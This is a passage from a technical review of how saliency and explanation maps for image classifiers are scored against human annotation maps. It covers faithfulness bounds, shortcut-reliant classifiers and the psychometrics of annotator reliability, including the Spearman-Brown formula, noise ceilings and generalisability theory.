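When both known correlations are 0.5, the explanation may be perfectly faithful or may be negatively correlated with the model's evidence. Two positive correlations guarantee a positive $r_{EM}$ only if their squares add up to more than 1. The best average correlation in Ayyar and colleagues' comparison on SALICON was 0.676. For an image with that score, $r_{MH}$ would have to exceed 0.74 to guarantee a positive $r_{EM}$. In the last row of the table, the model's evidence is uncorrelated with the human map, so an explanation that scores 0.9 can't be very faithful.

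These are worst cases. If the remainders $U$ and $V$ are uncorrelated, $r_{EM}$ equals the product of the other two correlations, which is 0.25 in the first row. A good explanation method should give a higher $r_{EM}$, because it follows the model even where the model differs from people, which makes $r_{UV}$ positive. But $U$ and $V$ are the parts of the two maps that the human map does not account for, so no comparison with $H$ can reveal $r_{UV}$.

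Adding annotators removes noise from $H$, which tends to raise $r_{EH}$ and $r_{MH}$ towards the values they would have with an unlimited panel. This can somewhat narrow the range of possible values for $r_{EM}$. But if both correlations would be 0.5 with an unlimited panel, the range still spans −0.5 to 1 however many people take part. Researchers also usually don't know $r_{MH}$, and without it even an $r_{EH}$ of 0.9 is compatible with any value of $r_{EM}$.

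The calculation also assumes that a map $M$ exists. Jacovi and Goldberg note that treating heat maps as faithful explanations requires assuming that parts of the input contribute independently. If a classifier answers "wolf" only when it finds snow together with a grey shape, no single map fully describes its reasoning.

### The assumption behind annotated datasets

Dembinsky and colleagues classify plausibility under interpretability, meaning how people receive an explanation, and fidelity as a technical property. They define fidelity to include completeness as well as correctness, so a map that shows only one of several features the model used is not fully faithful.

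The review's scheme counts comparison with a ground-truth dataset towards both fidelity and plausibility. The review's companion website, run by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, explains how to tell which one a given dataset measures. The comparison measures fidelity if the way the data were generated fixes the correct explanation, and plausibility if the correct explanation comes from human judgement. The website lists 69 of the 119 references in this group under human annotation and 50 under synthetic data, so by that rule most of the group measures plausibility.

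DFKI also notes that both kinds of dataset rest on the assumption that a model which predicts accurately must be using the intended reasons. This is sensible for synthetic data with a single informative feature, since the model has no other way to be accurate. With photographs, a model may instead rely on a coincidence such as the snow, or on a valid cue that the annotators never mentioned. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore warn that human annotations can't capture a model's reliance on context.

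One safeguard, which DFKI credits to Fan and colleagues (2022), is to score only images that the classifier labels correctly and with sufficient confidence. But the wolf classifier labels a wolf in the snow correctly while ignoring the wolf, so that image can stay in the benchmark. Of the ten photographs shown to the students, the filter would remove the two that the classifier mislabeled, which were the only ones where the animal and the background suggested different labels.

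### Using the comparison to measure the model

Some researchers use the same comparison to study the classifier. If the explanation method stays fixed and is reasonably faithful, a low score suggests that the classifier relies on something people wouldn't. *REVEX* holds that scores for locating objects depend mainly on the network, and recommends the pointing game for checking whether a model attends to the desired region, for example in healthcare.

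*Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, develops this into a measure to report alongside accuracy by averaging each image's IoU or pointing-game result over a dataset. The human regions came from existing information, such as the position of the mouth in a photograph of a face, so nobody marked reasons specifically for the study.

The first test used images of handwritten digits with a small coloured square added to the corner. One classifier was trained on images where the colour always matched the digit, and another on images where the colour was random. Both were at least 98% accurate when the colours matched. With random colours, the first classifier's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 46.1%, which shows without any explanation map that it had relied on the square. The explanation maps were consistent with this, as the most important pixel was on the digit in 4.8% of images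 for the first classifier, compared with 69.9% for the second.

In a test on faces that was harder to interpret, Bang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect smiles on photographs in which hair colour almost always predicted whether the person was smiling. It was 93.6% accurate on faces with a similar bias and 66.2% accurate on a balanced set, and its most important point never fell on the mouth. They then trained three classifiers on balanced photographs. All three were 92–93% accurate, but their most important point fell on the mouth in 84%, 39% and 0.2% of images respectively. For the third classifier, that point was more often on the nose. Judged by the mouth alone, this classifier looks like the biased one, despite its balanced training data and high accuracy. A low score therefore showed that a classifier departed from the chosen region, but other evidence was needed to tell whether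 that was a fault.

Bang and colleagues' largest study covered 195 classifiers trained on ImageNet, with 1 million to 200 million parameters. They scored all of them using vanilla gradients, which rate each pixel by how much a slight change to it would change the class score. They also scored the 150 with convolutional layers using Grad-CAM. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with vanilla gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so the explanation method matters more than *REVEX* suggests. Some accurate classifiers scored low, and some inaccurate ones scored high.

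Bang and colleagues recommend using the same explanation method for every model in a comparison. This works only if the method is about equally faithful to each model. When the method was vanilla gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but vanilla gradients produce rectangular blocks on transformers, and Bang and colleagues don't consider the two sets of scores comparable.

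Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, define alignment as a property of a classifier and an explanation method together, which seems more accurate. They also state that a combination isn't better simply because it resembles human behaviour. On chest X-rays, they compared explanation maps with one radiologist's gaze, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. A vision transformer scored 0.65 when most of its weights stayed frozen during training on the X-rays, and 0.48 when all of them could change. However, the mostly frozen version was less accurate, at 73.8% against 81.3%. This accuracy gap amounts to only eight of the 107 test images, so the result is suggestive at best.

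The highest similarity, 0.82, came from Mamba, a newer type of network that was also the least accurate at 63.6%. The Pearson correlation between its maps and the radiologist's gaze was about zero. Stefani and colleagues take this to mean that the maps cover the right area but don't show which parts of it matter most. They used a different explanation method for Mamba, so the result could also reflect that method more than the network.

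### Training a model towards human maps

If a comparison can measure how a model differs from people, developers can also try to reduce the difference. Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, adjusted a vision transformer so that its attention would resemble the human maps in SALICON. Only the attention weights could change, which are about a third of the network's parameters. Training minimised the sum of two quantities:

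$$L = L_{\text{distill}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{KL}}$ is the distance between the human map and the model's attention rollout, a map that combines the attention weights from all the layers. $L_{\text{distill}}$ penalises changes to the final internal summary of the image, which the network uses to predict the label. With $\lambda = 1$, the two terms have equal weight. As a control, Knights trained another copy on human maps paired with the wrong images.

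The trained model matched people more closely than the original and the control did on all five measures of similarity, and statistical tests gave strong evidence that its accuracy had not changed. The same approach failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with maps produced by Grad-CAM. The correlation between those maps and the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and the network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

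Knights concludes that the transformer became easier to interpret without losing accuracy. But the training acted directly on the map while discouraging changes to the information behind the prediction, so the map might have become more like human maps while the model went on using much the same evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common criterion by which an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. By that criterion, the unchanged accuracy might count against attention rollout, although two equally accurate models can still disagree on individual images.

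Knights considers the possibility that the model merely learned to copy where people look. The main argument against this is that the original model favoured large objects, whereas the trained one favoured small objects, as people do, without being explicitly instructed to. But the human maps contain that preference, so a model that copied them would acquire it too. A better test would be to hide the parts people attend to and see whether the trained model's predictions worsen more than the original's.

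Training a model on a benchmark's human maps would also make those maps less reliable for scoring its explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues warn of a similar problem with explanation methods that optimise a metric while producing their output: the metric may then stop being a reliable check.

### Restricting the score to models that use the human region

Defenders of consensus maps can reply that the objection applies only to models that differ from people, and that a benchmark can exclude those models. The bound supports this reply, because when $r_{MH} = 1$ the square-root term is zero and $r_{EM}$ equals $r_{EH}$, so the score measures faithfulness exactly.

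However, the match has to be very close. Even with $r_{MH} = 0.95$, an explanation that scores 0.6 could have a true faithfulness from 0.32 to 0.82, and one that scores 0.7 could have a true faithfulness from 0.44 to 0.89, so the explanation with the lower score could still be more faithful. The match must also hold for each image in the benchmark, since a classifier might recognise one boat by its hull and another by the water around it.

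Researchers would need to establish the match without using explanation maps, because relying on the maps to validate the model and then on the model to validate the maps would be circular. The digits with random colours and the balanced faces show how to test for a particular shortcut, by removing it and checking whether accuracy falls. But passing such a test rules out only that shortcut. A smile classifier that doesn't need hair colour may be using the mouth, the nose or a feature nobody has tested.

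*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) observes that an explanation method that shifts importance onto the foreground object, regardless of what the model does, will score higher on measures of this kind. If every model in the benchmark relies on the foreground, that method will be right each time without responding to the model. To detect this, the benchmark would also need models known to rely on something else, and the human map would be wrong for those models.

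## How many annotators a reliable map needs: classical test theory

Even a benchmark limited to models that use the human region would depend on how accurately a few annotators had located that region. Psychologists faced the same problem with exams and questionnaires, since one sitting measures what a person knows imperfectly. They developed classical test theory, which treats every score as the sum of a repeatable part and an error. Researchers can use it to calculate how many annotators a reliable consensus map needs.

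### True score and error

In an exam, the things measured are people, and each question is another measurement of them. In a saliency map, the things measured are the locations in one image, and each annotator measures every location once. If $h_i(p)$ is the value that annotator $i$ gives to location $p$, the model is

$$h_i(p) = T(p) + e_i(p)$$

$T(p)$ is the **true score**, the average value that the location would get from an unlimited number of annotators doing the same task. With yes-or-no marks, it equals the share $q$ of the population that would mark the location. "True" here only means repeatable, so a location that nearly everyone marks by mistake has a high true score. The error $e_i(p)$ is annotator $i$'s difference from that average.

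Brain researchers already treat maps as sets of test scores. Feilong, Nastase and colleagues (2023), in *The individualized neural tuning model*, mapped how strongly each point on the surface of a person's brain responds to faces, treating each scanning run as a test that scores every point. Noise made the maps from four runs differ, so they averaged them and estimated the reliability of the average at 0.61 in one set of participants and 0.76 in another.

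Those runs measured the same brain repeatedly, whereas annotators are different people. The error in a human map therefore includes real differences of opinion as well as mouse slips, and the model can't separate the two.

If $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true scores across the image and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of one annotator's errors, the reliability of a single annotator is

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

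Nobody can observe $T$, but two annotators' maps share it. If their errors are unrelated, the covariance of the two maps is $\sigma_T^2$, and dividing it by the total variance gives their correlation, $\rho_1$. More generally, Feilong and colleagues show that two maps of the same true scores, with reliabilities $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$, have a correlation of $\sqrt{\rho_a\rho_b}$.

### Estimating reliability from the annotations

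The simplest estimate is the average correlation between pairs of annotators. In the earlier example of the dog on grass, A and B correlate at 0.76, A and C at 0.36, and B and C at 0.19, for an average of 0.43.

With more annotators, researchers often use **split-half reliability**. They divide the annotators at random into two groups, average the maps within each group, and correlate the two averages. This gives the reliability of a map made by half the annotators, which is lower than that of the full map. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) gives the standard correction, where $r_{\text{half}}$ is the correlation between the halves:

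$$\rho_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1+r_{\text{half}}}$$

The correlation from a single split can be high or low by chance, so researchers average over many splits. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) used 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They split the raters 20 times into groups of 12 and 13. The average correlation was 0.50, which the Spearman-Brown correction raises to 0.67. People rated whole images instead of locations, but the arithmetic is the same.

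The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) uses all the annotators at once. It compares how much the locations differ from each other with how much the annotators differ about the same location. For $k$ annotators, let $MS_B$ be $k$ times the variance of the locations' averages, and let $MS_W$ be the average variance among annotators at one location. Then

$$\mathrm{ICC}(1,1) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (k-1)\,MS_W}, \qquad \mathrm{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B}$$

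The first is the reliability of one annotator, and the second is that of the average of $k$ annotators. For the dog, $MS_B$ is 0.398 and $MS_W$ is 0.111, so the reliability is 0.46 for one annotator and 0.72 for the three-person consensus map. Both estimates are very rough because they come from only nine patches.

Other versions of the ICC differ in how they treat an annotator who marks more than others everywhere. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* explains that ICC(1,1) assumes no such systematic differences. ICC(2,1) treats the raters as a random sample from a larger population, and ICC(3,1) treats them as the only raters of interest. The error term in ICC(3,1) excludes differences in how much annotators mark overall. This suits a benchmark scored by Pearson correlation, which doesn't change when every value in a map rises by the same amount. Mean absolute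 difference does change, so a benchmark that uses it should count these differences as error.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

Since averaging $k$ maps divides the variance of independent errors by $k$ and leaves the true scores alone, the reliability of the consensus map is

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2/k} = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom by $\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2$ and multiplying both by $k$. This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. The split-half correction is the case $k=2$. Solving for $k$ gives the number of annotators needed to reach a target reliability $\rho^*$:

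$$k = \frac{\rho^*}{1-\rho^*}\cdot\frac{1-\rho_1}{\rho_1}$$

The answer must be rounded up to a whole person.

| Reliability of one annotator | Annotators for 0.8 | Annotators for 0.9 | Annotators for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 81 | 171 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 9 |

The first factor in the formula is 4 for a target reliability of 0.8, 9 for 0.9 and 19 for 0.95, so each step up roughly doubles the number of annotators needed. The other factor depends on the task. The ten annotators per photograph in Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark would reach 0.8 only if a single annotator had a reliability of at least 0.29. The five people who marked the gender and environment photographs in Saliency-Bench would need a single-annotator reliability of at least 0.44.

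A modest change in the task can greatly change how many annotators are needed, so a number taken from another study may be badly wrong. For the human semantic ratings in *SCRIBE* (2026), reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take about 14 raters when people judged items out of context and 25 to 29 when they judged them in context.

A small pilot can also give a misleading estimate of reliability. *Better Together*, a study of how consistently people grade intelligence reports, computed the ICC for every subset of its 15 raters. The average rose from 0.498 for two raters to 0.897 for 15, close to the 0.88 that Spearman-Brown predicts from the two-rater average. But the 95% interval for two raters ran from 0.196 to 0.799. To reach 0.8, a researcher would recruit 33 raters if the pilot's ICC fell at the bottom of that interval and three if it fell at the top.

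### A check against repeated annotation

The formula predicts what would happen if somebody collected the annotations again, so the most direct test is to collect them again. Wong and Paritosh (2022) did this in *k-Rater Reliability* for WordSim-353, a list of 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity. Language researchers use only the average of the 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh point out that researchers who use averages usually report the agreement between individual raters, which understates the reliability of the averages. They propose reporting **k-rater reliability**, the chance-adjusted agreement between two independent sets of $k$-person averages.

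They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair on Mechanical Turk. For each $k$ from 1 to 13, they drew $k$ ratings per pair from each set, averaged them, and measured the agreement between the two sets of averages with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The agreement was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Putting 0.574 into the Spearman-Brown formula gives a predicted agreement of 0.946 for averages of 13.

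In a harder test, Wong and Paritosh applied the formula to only two ratings per pair from one of the new sets. Its predictions still closely followed the measured curve up to 13, a point that takes 26 ratings per pair to measure directly. For the original data, ICC(13) was 0.950, and a bootstrap, which imitates new annotation by resampling the existing ratings, gave 0.953.

This is good evidence for the formula when researchers average numerical ratings of separate items. It is weaker evidence for heat maps, because a map's pixels are not separate items.

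Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of individual raters as well as that of their average. This seems important for saliency maps. If 81 annotators each had an individual reliability of 0.1, their consensus map would have a reliability of 0.9, but any two of their maps would barely resemble each other. A reader who saw only the 0.9 would probably assume that the annotators largely agreed.

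### The noise ceiling

Error in the consensus map also limits the score that any explanation map can get. Suppose that an explanation map matches the true scores perfectly. Its reliability is then 1, and by the rule for two maps it correlates with the consensus map at

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{1\cdot\rho_k} = \sqrt{\rho_k}$$

This is the **noise ceiling**. If one annotator has a reliability of 0.3, three annotators give

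$$\rho_3 = \frac{3\times0.3}{1+2\times0.3} \approx 0.56, \qquad r_{\max} = \sqrt{0.56} \approx 0.75$$

so a perfect explanation map scores about 0.75. Every other map loses the same proportion. If $r_{ET}$ is an explanation's correlation with the true scores, and the explanation is unrelated to the annotators' errors, its expected score is

$$r_{EH} = r_{ET}\sqrt{\rho_k}$$

An explanation with a true correlation of 0.6 therefore scores 0.45. Someone who assumes the maximum score is 1 would think the explanation matches the human map much less closely than it does.

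The ceiling rises quickly as the first ratings are added, then levels off. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe street scenes looked, the ceiling was 0.366 with one rating per image, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. Re Depaolini and Hasson's reliability of 0.67 gives a ceiling of 0.82.

Some published scales use the correlation between two people as their upper limit, which is lower than the ceiling. Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning what and where to attend*. They built ClickMe, an online game in which players painted the parts of a photograph that mattered most for recognising the object, while a neural network tried to identify it from those parts alone. The game produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. After blurring, two players' maps of the same photograph correlated at 0.58,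 and the researchers treated this level of agreement as 100% when scoring their networks.

But 0.58 is the reliability of one player's map, so a perfect map would correlate with that player's map at the square root of 0.58, or 0.76, which is 131% on that scale. Their best network scored 88.6%, meaning it matched a player's map a little less well than another player's map would. The comparison is useful as long as readers don't take 100% to be the best possible score.

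### Correcting a score for unreliable maps

Dividing an observed score by the ceiling estimates what it would be with unlimited annotators:

$$r_{ET} = \frac{r_{EH}}{\sqrt{\rho_k}}$$

Psychologists call this **correction for attenuation**. In the example, dividing 0.45 by 0.75 gives back 0.6. The correction helps when comparing scores across benchmarks. Suppose an explanation method scores 0.45 on a benchmark with three annotators per image and 0.55 on another with thirty, and that one annotator has a reliability of 0.3 on both. The corrected scores are 0.60 and 0.57, so the method's higher raw score on the second benchmark came from the extra annotators. Within one benchmark, dividing every method's average score by the same ceiling doesn't change their ranking.

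The corrected score depends heavily on the reliability estimate. If the pilot estimate for the three-person map were 0.30 instead of 0.56, the observed score of 0.45 would be corrected to 0.82. If it were 0.80, the corrected score would be 0.50. Underestimating reliability can push the corrected score above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The correction also increases the standard error. A score of 0.45 with a standard error of 0.05 becomes 0.60 with a standard error of 0.07, before accounting for uncertainty in the reliability estimate. A paper that reports a corrected score should also report the raw score and the reliability estimate.

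It is also debatable which errors to correct for. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained each of their networks ten times from different random starting points, and the ten sets of predictions correlated at 0.81 to 0.91, depending on the network. They therefore computed a lower ceiling for a single trained network:

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\rho_{\text{human}}\cdot\rho_{\text{model}}}$$

This reduced the ceiling from 0.82 to between 0.74 and 0.78. Explanation maps can also be unstable. LIME, for example, gives somewhat different results each time it hides a new random set of patches. Correcting for that instability makes sense if the goal is to measure how good the method would be averaged over many runs. But a doctor who sees one LIME map gets its random errors too, and a corrected score would leave them out.

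The correction fails if the explanation shares the annotators' errors. A model trained to imitate human gaze could learn some of the noise in its training maps and exceed the ceiling if the same consensus maps are later used to score it. Researchers can prevent this by scoring the model on new images, using maps from annotators whose data was not used in training.

### Where the model strains

A map has far fewer independent measurements than pixels. A 224 × 224 map has 50,176 pixels, but if annotators mark broad areas, it may contain only about 50 regions that vary independently. The usual approximate standard error of a correlation $r$ from $N$ independent points is $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{N}$. For a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.004 with 50,176 points and 0.13 with 50. A confidence interval based on the pixel count would therefore be much too narrow.

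The remedy is to resample whole images and whole annotators. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) does this for ratings by splitting its participants at random 10,000 times and drawing a fresh sample of scenes for each split. Separately, blurring averages out errors in neighbouring pixels, so two people's maps usually correlate more after blurring than before. The reliability of a blurred map is therefore a poor guide to the reliability of the same map with a narrower blur.

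A tendency that annotators show on every image counts as true score. In ClickMe, maps of different photographs still correlated at 0.18, which can't reflect what was in either picture. Marking the centre is an obvious candidate, because photographers tend to put the object there. Suppose that the 0.58 consists of 0.18 from a pattern common to all images and 0.40 from the particular image, and that the two parts are unrelated. Without the common pattern, one player's reliability would be

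$$\frac{0.58-0.18}{1-0.18} \approx 0.49$$

and reaching 0.8 would take five players instead of three. On the same assumption, one fixed map of the common pattern, used for every photograph, would correlate at $\sqrt{0.18} \approx 0.42$ with a player's map. This is over half the ceiling of 0.76, for an "explanation" that ignores both the picture and the model. Researchers should therefore report the score of a fixed central blob next to the noise ceiling.

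Other habits that annotators share, such as marking faces, also recur in both halves of every split and raise the reliability. Feilong and colleagues warn against confusing closeness to the true scores with validity. Errors from the choice of images or elicitation task require a model with more than one source of error, which generalisability theory provides.

Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, proves that as a test gains questions, its reliability approaches 1 at the rate the Spearman-Brown formula gives, if the questions come at random from a large pool and their errors are independent. For maps, the annotators take the place of the questions. The result doesn't require "parallel" measurements, with identical true scores and equal error variances, which many textbooks say the formula needs. Annotators don't meet that condition, since some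 are more careful than others.

With few measurements, though, the formula can overestimate reliability. One of Ellis's examples has three kinds of question with equal true-score variance but error variances of 3, 6 and 9 times that amount. A randomly chosen question has an average reliability of 0.164. From this, the formula predicts a reliability of 0.37 for three questions, but the actual average is 0.34. In Ellis's simulations, the formula also overestimated the reliability of short tests whose questions measure several things. An image may resemble such a test if some people mark the face and others trace the whole animal, so a small pilot on it could suggest too few annotators.

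### Why IoU needs a measured curve

The formula is derived from how averaging affects variance, and IoU involves neither an average nor a variance. Wong and Paritosh state that a formula is known only for ratings combined by their mean, and that none exists for majority votes. A hypothetical image shows how much correlation and IoU can differ. Of its 100 patches, ten would be marked by 90% of people, another twenty by 40%, and the rest by nobody. The table compares two independent groups of annotators, first by the correlation between their average maps and then by the IoU of the regions that a majority in each group marked.

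| Annotators per group | Correlation of average maps | IoU of majority regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The correlations follow the Spearman-Brown formula. If the IoU had followed it, it would have risen from 0.50 to 0.75 with three annotators and 0.96 with 25. The IoU rises more slowly because the twenty disputed patches sit close to the 50% threshold, where a few votes can move a patch in or out of the region. A patch that exactly half the population would mark has a 50% chance of being included with any odd number of annotators. Keeping the average map without a threshold avoids most of this loss.

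A benchmark that uses IoU therefore has to measure how reliability changes with the number of annotators. The researcher draws two non-overlapping groups of $k$ annotators, builds a region from each group, computes the IoU of the two regions, repeats this many times and then increases $k$. The method works for any score, including the pointing game, but $k$ can't exceed half the number of annotators available, so estimating the reliability of a 25-person map takes at least 50 people.

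Comparing a small group with the whole panel avoids that limit, but the resulting correlation is higher than the small group's reliability. If the panel's average is nearly free of error, the correlation is roughly the square root of that reliability. In *MultiEmo-Bench* (2026), a dataset of the emotions that images evoke, the votes of 20 annotators correlated at 0.836 with the votes of all 193, which the researchers took as a sign that 20 were enough. The 20 were also part of the 193, which raised the correlation further. If the annotators' errors are independent, the reliability of the 20-person votes was at most $0.836^2$, or about 0.70, and this is also the most that two separate groups of 20 would be expected to correlate. That may still have been enough for the researchers' purpose.

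### Why no cut-off suits every use

Researchers commonly aim for a reliability of 0.7 or 0.8. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the conventional cut-offs for individual raters should apply to averages. A cut-off also hides the uncertainty in the estimate. *Development of a Performance Monitoring Instrument for Rating Explosives Search Dog Performance* used a cut-off of 0.7, and the average of 15 raters' scores for "control" passed with a reliability of 0.752. But the 95% interval ran from 0.543 to 0.898, and a single rater's reliability was only 0.168.

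Reliability also depends on how much the true scores vary across the image, because the formula includes $\sigma_T^2$ as well as the error. Cropping the hypothetical image to the thirty patches that at least some people mark would not change the marks in those patches. But it would lower the reliability of one annotator from 0.60 to 0.23 and raise the number of annotators needed for a reliability of 0.8 from 3 to 14. The full image gives a higher reliability because all the annotators leave the background blank. A benchmark of single objects on plain backgrounds can therefore pass a reliability cut-off easily, even if its annotators disagree about every part of the object.

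The required reliability depends most on how the researcher will use the scores. Suppose a researcher can afford 3,000 human maps and wants to know which of two explanation methods is closer to people. The methods' true correlations are 0.6 and 0.5, one annotator has a reliability of 0.3, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across images.

| Design | Reliability of each consensus map | Expected difference in scores | Standard error of the difference |
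|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 images, 3 annotators each | 0.56 | 0.075 | 0.006 |
| 100 images, 30 annotators each | 0.93 | 0.096 | 0.020 |

With three annotators per image, the expected difference is about twelve times its standard error, while with thirty it is about five times. The three-annotator design is therefore much better at ranking the methods, even though it fails the 0.8 cut-off. Noise in its maps would probably make the difference vary more from image to image, but even if that doubled the standard deviation, the design would still rank the methods better because it includes more images. For a hospital that wants to judge the explanation of one particular scan, thirty annotators are better, because errors in that scan's consensus map can't average out across other images.

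## Sources of error beyond the annotator: generalisability theory

A calculation of how many annotators a map needs assumes that only the annotators would change if somebody collected the map again. But a second research group might also use a different elicitation task, such as clicking instead of eye tracking. Classical test theory has a single error term, so it can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the annotators. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced generalisability theory in 1963 to deal with this kind of problem, and their book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972) is still a standard reference. The theory splits the error by source and estimates the size of each part.

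Generalisability theory calls the sources of error **facets**. For example, *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, a study of creativity tests, has three facets, because a person's score may depend on the rater, the test item and the family of tasks the item belongs to. For a human map of one image, the things measured are still the locations, and the facets are annotators and elicitation tasks.

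Generalisability theory replaces the true score with a **universe score**, a location's average over all the annotators and tasks that the researcher would accept as substitutes for the ones used. The same set of maps can therefore be reliable or unreliable depending on which substitutes the researcher accepts.

### Variance components

Suppose that every annotator does every task on the same image. The value that annotator $a$ gives to location $p$ in task $t$ is

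$$h_{at}(p) = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_a + \nu_t + \nu_{pa} + \nu_{pt} + \nu_{at} + \nu_{pat}$$

$\mu$ is the overall average and each $\nu$ is a departure from it. The variance of each $\nu$ is a **variance component**. The terms without a $p$ raise or lower a whole map by the same amount, for example when one annotator marks more than others everywhere. The terms with a $p$ change the map's shape. The values below are invented for illustration.

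| Component | What it represents | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Places people mark whoever they are and whatever the task | 0.30 |
| Location × annotator | Places that one person favours in every task | 0.10 |
| Location × task | Places that one task leads everybody to mark | 0.10 |
| Residual | Slips, and places that one person marks in one task only | 0.50 |

These four components add up to 1, so the expected correlation between two individual maps is the sum of the components they share. Maps by different people doing different tasks share only the location component and correlate at 0.30. If the people do the same task, their maps also share the location × task component and correlate at 0.40.

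Annotators in a benchmark that uses one task will therefore correlate at 0.40. A quarter of this agreement comes from the task, but no one could tell this from the benchmark's data.

### Generalisability studies and decision studies

The theory uses two kinds of study, as defined by CASMA (2021), a measurement centre at the University of Iowa. A **generalisability study**, or G study, collects data with varying facets and uses it to estimate the variance components. A **decision study**, or D study, uses those components to estimate the error of a particular measurement procedure, even if nobody has carried it out yet.

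For a G study of human maps, a researcher could have $n_a$ annotators each do $n_t$ tasks on the same image and run an analysis of variance. This gives four mean squares that involve location. $MS_p$ reflects how much the locations' overall averages differ, $MS_{pa}$ how much the annotators' maps differ in shape, $MS_{pt}$ how much the tasks' maps differ in shape, and $MS_{pat}$ what is left. Every mean square also contains some residual variance, so the researcher has to subtract it:

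$$\hat\sigma^2_{pa} = \frac{MS_{pa}-MS_{pat}}{n_t}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{pt} = \frac{MS_{pt}-MS_{pat}}{n_a}$$

$$\hat\sigma^2_{p} = \frac{MS_p-MS_{pa}-MS_{pt}+MS_{pat}}{n_a n_t}$$

The residual component is $MS_{pat}$ itself. With ten annotators and two tasks, the invented components would on average produce mean squares of 7.7, 0.7, 1.5 and 0.5. Putting these into the last formula gives $(7.7-0.7-1.5+0.5)/20 = 0.30$, which matches the invented component.

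The estimates can be poor. A component can even come out negative by chance, and researchers then usually set it to zero. With two tasks, the location × task component depends on one comparison. If the pilot compares clicking with sharpening a blurred image, which are rather similar, the component may be much smaller than it would be for clicking and free viewing.

In the D study, the researcher chooses new values of $n_a$ and $n_t$ and calculates

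$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pa}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pat}}{n_a n_t}}$$

This is the **generalisability coefficient**, the counterpart of reliability in classical theory. With a single facet, it follows the Spearman-Brown formula, as Ellis notes. Here, however, each component shrinks only when the researcher adds more of its own facet.

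| Design | Maps per image | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 annotators, one task, and only that task matters | 10 | 0.87 |
| 10 annotators, one task, generalising across tasks | 10 | 0.65 |
| 20 annotators, one task, generalising across tasks | 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 annotators, each doing two tasks, generalising across tasks | 20 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited annotators, one task, generalising across tasks | Unlimited | 0.75 |

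The top two rows describe the same ten maps. Their average has a variance of 0.46 across locations, made up of 0.30 for location, 0.10 for location × task, 0.01 for location × annotator and 0.05 for the residual. The location × task variance comes from places that the task leads every annotator to mark. If the researcher is interested only in that task, this variance is part of what they want to measure, and the coefficient is $0.40/0.46 = 0.87$. If the map is supposed to show what people find important however they are asked, this variance is error, and the coefficient is $0.30/0.46 = 0.65$.

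Doubling the number of annotators halves the 0.01 and the 0.05 but doesn't change the 0.10, so the coefficient only reaches 0.70 with twenty annotators and can't exceed $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$ with any number. Having the original ten annotators each do two tasks also produces twenty maps, but it halves the 0.10 and raises the coefficient to 0.78. If a different ten people did the second task, the coefficient would rise slightly further, to 0.79, because the location × annotator component would be averaged over twenty people instead of ten.

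The choice also affects the noise ceiling. A ceiling calculated from the 0.87 would suggest that a perfect explanation map could score 0.93, but a map that perfectly matched the average over all tasks would be expected to score only 0.81 against these ten annotators.

Ellis cautions that the variance components describe the whole universe of possible measurements, and that the measurements a researcher actually collects may have somewhat different variances. A D study predicts how designs perform on average, so a researcher who has recruited a panel should re-estimate the coefficient from that panel's maps.

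### Fixed and random facets

Treating a facet as **random** means treating its conditions as a sample from a larger set of interchangeable conditions. The creativity study, for example, treated its raters as a sample from an unlimited pool. Treating a facet as **fixed** means treating the conditions in the study as the only ones of interest. In the table above, annotators are random in every row, while the task is fixed in the top row and random in the others.

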